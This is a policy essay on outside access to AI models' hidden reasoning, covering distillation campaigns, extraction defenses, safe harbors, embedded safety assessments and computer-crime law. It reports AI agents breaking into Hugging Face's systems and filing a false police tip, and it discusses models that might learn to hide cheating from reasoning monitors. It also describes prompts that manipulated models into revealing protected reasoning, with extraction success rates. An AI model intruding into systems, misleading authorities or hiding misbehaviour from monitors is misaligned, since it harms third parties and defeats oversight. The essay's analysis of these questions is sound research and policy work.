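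Lawmakers have shown more interest in official inspectors. One New York bill would make large developers hire outside verifiers and show them unredacted material, and a Massachusetts bill would require an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, had no provision for security research.

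In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical guidance, released a draft on managing misuse risks. According to disclose.io, the draft recommends that developers offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith. The guidance is voluntary, and the agency had not issued a final version by August 2026.

### What companies have done

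HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbor launched in January 2026, is the most detailed text available to companies. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms and promises not to sue or report researchers. The promise covers "bypassing technological measures we use to protect the AI system in scope", which is what the researcher in case C does. The statement lists copying a system to create a competing product as an example of conduct that may not qualify, so it probably would not protect case D.

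Case C is still not entirely safe. Another of those examples is "exfiltration of sensitive data", and a company could argue that hidden reasoning is sensitive. The statement also contains no express promise to keep a researcher's account open, and it binds only the company that adopts it. CyberScoop reports that participating companies can advertise their participation with a banner on their HackerOne profiles.

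Some AI developers have voluntarily taken steps to protect this research. Stanford HAI says that after the 2024 paper came out, Anthropic created a program to reward people who find jailbreaks that could expose dangerous weaknesses, such as help with biological weapons. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers disclosed the results properly, but it made no explicit legal promise.

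In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious safety risks even when they don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program addressed one of the main complaints of 2024, that companies protected and rewarded little besides security research. Seven months after opening the program, OpenAI announced its ban on extracting protected reasoning, with no exception for safety research.

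## The case for keeping reasoning closed

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, explains why the company guards its models' hidden reasoning. Its ban on extracting protected reasoning took effect the same day. The main argument for keeping reasoning closed is that anyone who extracts it in bulk can build a model with the original's abilities but without its safeguards. Supporters also point out that the reasoning can contain private or dangerous material, and some worry that it would stop being useful evidence of how a model thinks if outsiders could read it.

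Supporters of closed reasoning can accept that safety researchers would learn a lot from reading it. The text records how the model reached its answer, and people trying to copy the model want it for much the same reason.

### Why copiers want the exact text

To train a student model by imitation, a developer adjusts it to make each token in a teacher model's examples more likely. If an example contains only a question and an answer, it doesn't show how the teacher reached the answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so on a hard problem the student may just memorize the answer. The full reasoning divides the problem into steps small enough to imitate. It also shows where the teacher checked a result or gave up on an approach, which a finished answer rarely does.

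*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) cites earlier research in which student models trained on a teacher model's reasoning did much better than those trained on its answers alone. A summary of the reasoning falls somewhere between the two. It might mention that the teacher suspected a memory error in a program but leave out the many small inferences that led there.

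An early advantage can also grow if the developer later uses reinforcement learning. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026) that a student model with a better start solves more of the training problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

### OpenAI's comparison of two students

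OpenAI tested how much the exact text of the reasoning matters. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes the design. A teacher model of the company's Astra class worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the teacher's full reasoning and the other on the summaries that users can see. A Chinese report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), adds that the second student also received the final answers.

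Both students then had a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI scored them on two cybersecurity tests. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in browser software and similar programs.

| Test | Stage | Limit on reasoning | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Highest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
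| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Highest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Highest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Highest | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on full reasoning scored higher than the other student on both tests at the highest limit, about 520,000 tokens in a weighted count of the model's output. At about 16,000 tokens, it scored lower on ExploitBench. It may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens before it finished.

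OpenAI concluded that large amounts of exact reasoning can teach skills beyond the original tasks, even when those tasks were authorized and defensive. The comparison is fairly convincing on that point, because both students started as the same model. But OpenAI tested only that model and one way of training it, and says it will test others. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

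Even if the figures are accurate, they show that hiding the exact text is only a partial defense. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored almost three quarters as high as the other student on ExploitBench and about four fifths as high on SEC-bench Pro, though some of that presumably came from its starting ability. Zhang and colleagues also found in March 2026 that withholding reasoning does not by itself prevent others from copying a model's capabilities.

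### The July campaign and the new defenses

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that somebody had tried to collect its models' hidden reasoning on a large scale. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the company's timeline. OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the pattern, though it has not said that all the prompts succeeded. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it says it had completely stopped the campaign.

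In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI says the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning in readable form, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but it published no technical evidence for that attribution and could not say whether all the activity was connected. The campaign is therefore good evidence that someone wanted a great deal of hidden reasoning, but weaker evidence of who was responsible.

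OpenAI has since strengthened its defenses. It trains its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check users' messages for extraction attempts and the models' replies for leaked reasoning. OpenAI's servers also tie each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discard the reasoning if someone changes the earlier messages.

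In an internal test of these defenses, six attacking models tried to extract reasoning using only the information an outside user would have, and changed tactics based on the replies. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with the defenses it had at its September release, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

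OpenAI changed both the model and the defenses between the two measurements, so the test can't show how much each contributed. It does show that the company could make extraction much harder in a few months, at least for attackers like these. It also suggests that the text was poorly protected before. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more than a month after it stopped the July campaign, and the attackers still succeeded more than half the time in one version of the test.

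Anthropic reports similar progress. Early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but acknowledges that it charges for blocked requests and that some programmers had to restructure their software. OpenAI's report gives no figure for mistaken blocks.

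These defenses also reduce safety. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when an AI agent works on its own. The reasoning is often the first sign that the agent has stopped following orders, and without it a customer may not notice until the agent has done something destructive. OpenAI can monitor the reasoning for the customer, but the customer has to trust it to do so.

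### The national-security argument

The Frontier Model Forum shares OpenAI's concern about lost safeguards. It warns that if a copier trains a model on programming examples alone, the model may write excellent code without having learned to refuse to help with a cyberattack. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic adds that if the copier publishes the new model, its dangerous abilities can spread beyond any one government's control.

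This is plausible, but OpenAI's comparison measures skill, which doesn't show how often a student model would refuse a dangerous request. A company that distills a model could also add its own safeguards. The argument depends on the prediction that it won't, or that its safeguards will be weaker.

CNAS is more concerned with China. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. By training on American models' outputs, these companies benefit from computing done on American chips and can save their own chips for other work. Once one company has a better model, the others can distill from it. CNAS says China's security services already use models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernization and mass surveillance.

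Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the imitation stage of training R1.

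However, much of this copying did not involve hidden reasoning. MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, targeted programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. This is an ordinary request for an explanation (case A), repeated on a massive scale. Moonshot did try to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but only in a later phase of its campaign.

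Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation official in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), they name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and list reasoning extraction among their advanced tactics. At least one detail is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the agencies include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

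Nobody outside these companies has measured how much distillation helps them. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Instead, it infers the benefit from the companies' behavior, since firms in such a competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much effort on something useless. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, is more cautious than the security agencies. Just Security quotes him calling distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

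Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026, Reuters reported that November. That description is accurate. The American agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes developers using stronger models' outputs in many parts of ordinary training. But the defense does not address the fraudulent accounts or the evasion of safeguards, which are the main objections of the American companies and of some members of Congress, who have proposed a law against the practice.

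Companies also have a simpler reason to keep the text closed. They spend heavily to develop a model, and a rival that copies it avoids much of that expense. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) call this an unfair advantage. They study rewriting the reasoning, instead of hiding it, so that it is less useful for training a copy. The American agencies similarly advise companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers.

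Altered text could be worse for safety research than no text. If a company mistakes a researcher for someone trying to distill its model and supplies altered text, the researcher might publish findings about reasoning the model never wrote.

### Private and dangerous material

Hidden reasoning can contain things that nobody meant to share. The best evidence is a paper from August 2026, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. The researchers found a way to read encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They then collected 315,320 encrypted blocks that programmers had posted online in records of their work, apparently without knowing what was inside. The blocks contained 367 pieces of personally identifiable information and 182 credentials, such as passwords or keys.

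The rate of about one sensitive item for every 570 blocks of reasoning is low, but a single working password can do a lot of damage, and a copier who extracts millions of blocks would find many such items. Hazardous information also appeared in reasoning that led to a refusal. A model may work out how to do something dangerous, decide not to help, and leave the details in the hidden reasoning.

The privacy objection is weak in case C, where any private information is mostly the researcher's own. The hazard objection is stronger, because the researcher could deliberately ask dangerous questions and read the reasoning behind the refusals. A safe harbor could exclude such questions, but that would also exclude research into whether the reasoning leaks dangerous information.

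The August researchers went well beyond case C by decoding blocks from other people's sessions. This decoding revealed a danger to programmers who did not know they were exposed, but a protection limited to a researcher's own sessions would not have covered it.

### What an audience might do to the evidence

Some people who want companies to monitor hidden reasoning, including Korbak and colleagues, argue that showing it to an audience would make it less reliable as evidence. If users posted screenshots of a model calling them stupid or considering cheating on a task, the company would be under pressure to stop this, and the easiest way would be to penalize such passages during training. The model might then learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would no longer warn the company.

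The risk comes from how a company responds to embarrassment, and is not inevitable when people can read the reasoning. A company could show the reasoning and commit not to train on it, although outsiders would find that promise hard to check. The size of the audience probably matters too, since ten researchers who report privately to the company create much less pressure than millions of users.

Even so, a researcher in case C who publishes a model's most alarming sentences could attract the same kind of publicity. Anyone who wants to forbid publication for that reason should explain why restricting the researcher would be better than restricting how the company trains its model.

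### Whether the argument applies to safety researchers

Most of this is an argument against the bulk copying in case D. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. CNAS's definition requires extraction "at scale" on behalf of a foreign adversary. A researcher who reads some reasoning, reports what it shows and deletes it meets neither definition.

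The amounts of text also differ greatly. A researcher who extracted 300 pieces of reasoning of 20,000 tokens each would have 6 million tokens, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's imitation stage. A small set of well-chosen examples might still teach a student model something, but it would hardly reproduce a leading model.

A better argument for closure is that a rule protecting small-scale extraction might give each user in a copying campaign an excuse. During the two busiest days of the July campaign, the suspicious users sent an average of four prompts each. Viewed alone, many of their accounts would have looked like a curious researcher's, and OpenAI could recognize the campaign only by comparing thousands of accounts. Anthropic says distillers already most commonly exploit accounts for education, security research and startups. Any protection for case C would therefore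 need a way to screen out copiers.

Publishing an extraction method is the most direct way a researcher in case C could help a company in case D. The researcher may take only a few pages of text, but a copier who reads the paper can use the method millions of times. The danger is greatest while the method still works. OpenAI said other companies' models shared the weakness its attackers had used, so a researcher who told only OpenAI before publishing would have left those companies exposed.

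In this case, though, copiers did not need the researchers' help. According to Johnson, outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, after the company had stopped the July campaign. One example can't show that copiers usually find such flaws before researchers do, but it weakens the assumption that a method stays secret as long as researchers keep quiet about it.

Researchers' reports can also make extraction harder. 新智元 reports that OpenAI trains its models to resist extraction partly on records of attacks by outside security researchers. OpenAI advises other developers to keep successful attacks and rerun them whenever they update their defenses. Once companies have fixed a flaw, the published method is much less useful to someone trying to copy a model, although it may suggest where to look for the next flaw. This favors private reporting to every affected company and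 a delay before publication, but not a ban on probing.

A company can also keep its models' reasoning closed without punishing everyone who extracts it. OpenAI could keep all its technical defenses and still promise not to sue a researcher who reported the flaw and deleted the text. That promise would do little for a foreign copier, who already has less to fear from an American lawsuit. A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts would be riskier for OpenAI, because it fights distillation by closing thousands or tens of thousands of suspicious accounts a week.

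## The case for supervised access

Supporters of supervised access think the right way to open hidden reasoning to scrutiny is for the company to show it to outsiders, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The safety researcher in case C would then not need to get past any safeguard or extract anything. Most of the objections to extraction would no longer apply, because the reasoning would stay on the company's machines and nobody would publish a method that copiers could use.

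People working inside a company can also see things that no customer could extract. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, makes this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. A researcher in case C can read a released model's reasoning on tasks they gave it but, like any other customer, can't see what an unreleased model wrote during training.

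### What companies offer voluntarily

A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how outsiders should report a flaw and how the company will respond, and a bug bounty adds a reward. Both are for researchers who have already found a flaw, so neither gives them raw reasoning to search for one. They also may not protect someone who extracted reasoning to find the flaw. OpenAI pays for reports of safety risks through its Safety Bug Bounty, but its ban on extraction has no exception for safety research.

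Programs for verified researchers usually provide credit for using a company's models, and some relax the filters for people who have proved who they are and what they are working on. They don't normally include raw reasoning, because these researchers use the same API as everyone else, which returns summaries. OpenAI could give chosen researchers the full reasoning text without changing its policy, which already allows exceptions for "specific partners".

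Contracts with third-party evaluators are the voluntary route most likely to include access to raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups tested GPT-5 for deception, the ability to undermine oversight and skill at cyberattacks, among other things.

In early 2026, each participating company gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one.

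Outsiders were reading the hidden reasoning of unreleased models months before OpenAI wrote its ban on extraction. The Frontier Model Forum also supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", saying they can help confirm safety claims and add expertise. Companies evidently accept that some outsiders may read hidden reasoning, and disagree with their critics mainly about who those outsiders should be and what they may say afterwards.

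### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor works inside a company for a time, using its systems and talking to its staff. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to give such assessors "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the pledge on September 12. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported ten days later that the company had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

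On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of OpenAI's description of three organizations' work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the fourth pilot.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
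| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | A place for its researchers to analyze model internals using Goodfire's own platform |
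| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, records of the model's work in training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. An assessor can compare checkpoints to look for when an unwanted behavior appeared.

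Transluce's terms are the clearest about hidden reasoning. They let its staff read models' raw reasoning for six weeks from early December, and the models include at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's pilot is longer, with six people spending four months at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the pilot's four areas of study, including whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. This matters for the case for monitoring because a monitor that reads the reasoning is useful only if a model's plans show up there.

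METR can set its own priorities and design experiments, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a separate test of its monitors. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It studies a model's internal computations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

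Transluce's staff work on site at OpenAI, using the company's devices and infrastructure. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the assessment. It reviews each staff member in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These precautions deal fairly well with the fear of copying, because an assessor on a supervised machine would find it much harder to take millions of pages of reasoning than a customer with thousands of accounts would.

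If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises it with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This is much better than the appeals process for ordinary users, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce plans to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

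OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In auditing, a cooling-off period usually stops examiners from moving straight into a job with the company they examined, since the hope of a job might make them lenient. The concern is practical here. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

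Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, even if a model's reasoning revealed a plan to deceive its testers. The Safety and Security Committee will still receive the full findings.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

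### How the terms compare with AEF-1

Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, to document the conditions of its pilot in the final report. This should help readers compare the pilot with other evaluations, though any restrictions on the pilot would still apply.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find (requirement 5.4). Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is meant to meet this requirement. It treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently, which matters for hidden reasoning.

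Transluce's disclosure policy defines a security vulnerability as a clearly undesirable flaw that attackers could soon exploit and that the developer can feasibly fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first, and for publicly available systems it generally waits no more than 60 days before telling the public. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. A working method for extracting hidden reasoning might well qualify as a vulnerability, and warning every affected company would avoid leaving some of them exposed.

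Transluce treats deception as a behavioral flaw. It decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of such flaws, because there may be no quick fix and the public may benefit from knowing sooner. If an assessor found in the raw reasoning that a released model was deliberately misleading its users, Transluce's ordinary policy would allow it to publish without waiting, but the pilot requires it to show OpenAI the report and consider redactions first.

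Transluce's policy permits this through an exception for binding agreements, under which Transluce tries to follow the spirit of its usual rules as far as the contract allows. An evaluator can therefore accept much tighter restrictions in return for privileged access and still comply with its own disclosure policy. The rule on internal-only models is the tightest of these restrictions. The 60-day limit would not have helped, because it applies only to publicly available systems.

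Transluce also reserves the right not to give developers advance notice if they lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives a company that wants early warning of flaws in its models a reason to offer outside researchers some protection.

### What governments can compel

Access under a contract depends on the company's consent, but the European Union's AI Act can give regulators access without it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself.

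The Commission can request access to a model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention chains of thought. An ordinary API would return only the summaries that customers see, so the Commission would probably have to ask specifically for the raw reasoning. A developer that refuses access to the model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

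The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This avoids the main weakness of voluntary access, which is that the company chooses who evaluates its model. But a researcher who suspects a problem has no right to demand an evaluation. The Act also protects confidential business information, and Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings.

The EU's code of practice covers more everyday research than the Commission's power to inspect, because signatories promise to show independent evaluators any available chains of thought. But the code is weaker, because signing is voluntary and companies select the evaluators. The Commission's power applies to developers whether or not they sign.

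A right to read hidden reasoning is of little use if the reasoning no longer reveals what a model is doing. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable at the expense of their "scrutability", or how well people can examine them. They point to the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. In such cases, investigators want to know whether an agent understood that it was doing harm, which its actions alone may not show.

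If O'Keefe and Winter are right, the law should address how companies build their models as well as who may inspect them. Keeping reasoning readable would help everyone who monitors it, starting with the developer. Governments would still have to decide whether outsiders should be allowed to read it.

### Whether companies can choose their own examiners

Critics of the OpenAI pilots object that the company selected the assessors, approved their staff and set the limits of what they could see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out what an assessor has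 missed, but if one who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

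This answers the charge that the pilots are empty, but not the complaint that OpenAI promised more. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz welcomes the program because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

Apollo raised a more serious complaint less than three weeks after the announcement. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo said on or before December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo would benefit from more access, but also from staying on good terms with OpenAI, so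 its willingness to complain makes the complaint somewhat more credible. The episode also suggests that the right to describe restrictions publicly has some value, even if it can't make OpenAI lift them.

Funding could also compromise an assessor's independence. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members contributing first. An assessor would then depend less on the company it was examining. But the same companies would still supply the money, and a fund would not by itself give assessors access to any company's models.

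Supporters can reasonably reply that some selection is unavoidable. A company cannot let everyone who asks read its unreleased models' reasoning, given how much effort others have put into stealing it. Giving the company the final say is harder to justify. A regulator or an independent committee could approve assessors and settle disputes about redactions, and the company could still raise specific security objections.

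Even a fair selection would exclude most researchers. Four organizations can't investigate every worrying behavior, and a small university group might notice something that none of them plans to study. Embedded assessors could help such groups by checking how faithfully the summaries reflect the raw reasoning. If they found the summaries reliable for some purposes, researchers in case B could use them with more confidence. Finding important omissions would strengthen the argument for protecting case C.

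### The dismissals at OpenAI

Supervised access also depends on employees willing to help outsiders understand what they are seeing. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 position paper on monitoring hidden reasoning. NPR reports that Korbak had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

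OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the researchers broke its rules for handling sensitive information. On October 9, it called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers deny mishandling information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reports that they considered working with external safety groups part of their jobs. In an open letter on October 8, they warned that communications about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" or to work in ways that had previously been normal at the company. The letter went to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which now hears disputes from embedded assessors.

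These accounts do not establish whether the researchers exceeded their authority. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for sharing secrets, even with a safety organization, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say as little as possible.

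That would weaken the pilots in a way their written terms can't fix. An assessor may be allowed to read millions of pages of reasoning but still need an employee to explain which training run produced them, or why a monitor failed to respond to a warning. When OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak argued that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access, and accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI responds that assessors can request more interviews and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Apollo's reports may give some idea of how well this works, since Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

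## Whether computer-crime and contract law reach this research

A researcher who extracts hidden reasoning breaks OpenAI's terms, but breaking a website's terms is not in itself a federal crime in the United States. Between 2020 and 2022, courts narrowed the main federal law against hacking so that it mostly applies to people who bypass a barrier to get into a computer. It is still unclear whether using prompts to make a model reveal its reasoning counts as bypassing a barrier. Contract law applies more clearly and is much less favorable to the researcher.

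### Two kinds of unauthorized access

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984. Its main provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by "exceeding" authorized access. The first phrase covers outsiders, such as a stranger who logs in with a stolen password, and the second covers insiders who may use the computer but get into a part of it that is off limits to them. The law applies to practically every computer connected to the internet, including an AI company's servers.

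Someone with a ChatGPT account is an insider in this sense. So case C, in which a safety researcher extracts the reasoning from their own sessions, depends mainly on the second phrase. The same law lets companies sue, generally if they can show at least $5,000 in losses.

For years, courts disagreed about whether insiders exceeded their authorized access by breaking a rule or only by getting past a technical barrier. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that, as a result, people who attacked a commercial machine learning service to study it faced different legal risks in different parts of the country.

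### How courts narrowed the law

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring sites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to post fake job seekers and fake jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, with a note in each posting that it wasn't real. The sites' terms banned false information, so the researchers asked the court to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech.

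The government replied that the researchers had no reason to fear prosecution. But the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible", and the court let the case proceed. It then decided that the research would not be a crime under the CFAA, which made the free-speech question moot.

The court reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and are mostly unread, so they give people poor warning of what is criminal. It also worried that each website would become "its own criminal jurisdiction" if its owner could define crimes through its terms. When a criminal law is ambiguous, courts prefer the narrower reading. The court added that breaking terms might still have consequences in civil law. *Sandvig* is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other courts.

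The Supreme Court took up the second phrase a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, was allowed to use a police database only for work, but he searched it to sell the information. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access. It asked whether the "gates" were up or down, meaning whether a person can or cannot get into a computer or a particular area of it. Van Buren could get into the database, so his bad motive for searching it did not matter.

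The Court preferred this test partly because it treats outsiders and insiders consistently, but did not settle what counts as a gate. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, points to two footnotes that are hard to reconcile. In one, the Court suggests that a gate checks a user's credentials, as a password prompt does. In the other, it declines to say whether only technical limits count or contracts and policies might too. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a test based on technical barriers, thinks lower courts must now distinguish real barriers from mere "speed bumps".

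### How hiQ won on hacking and lost on contract

hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, that let it continue. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the preliminary injunction. It divided computers into those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. A public web page belongs to the first group, so copying it was probably not access without authorization. The ruling doesn't help AI researchers much, because most of them study a model through an account.

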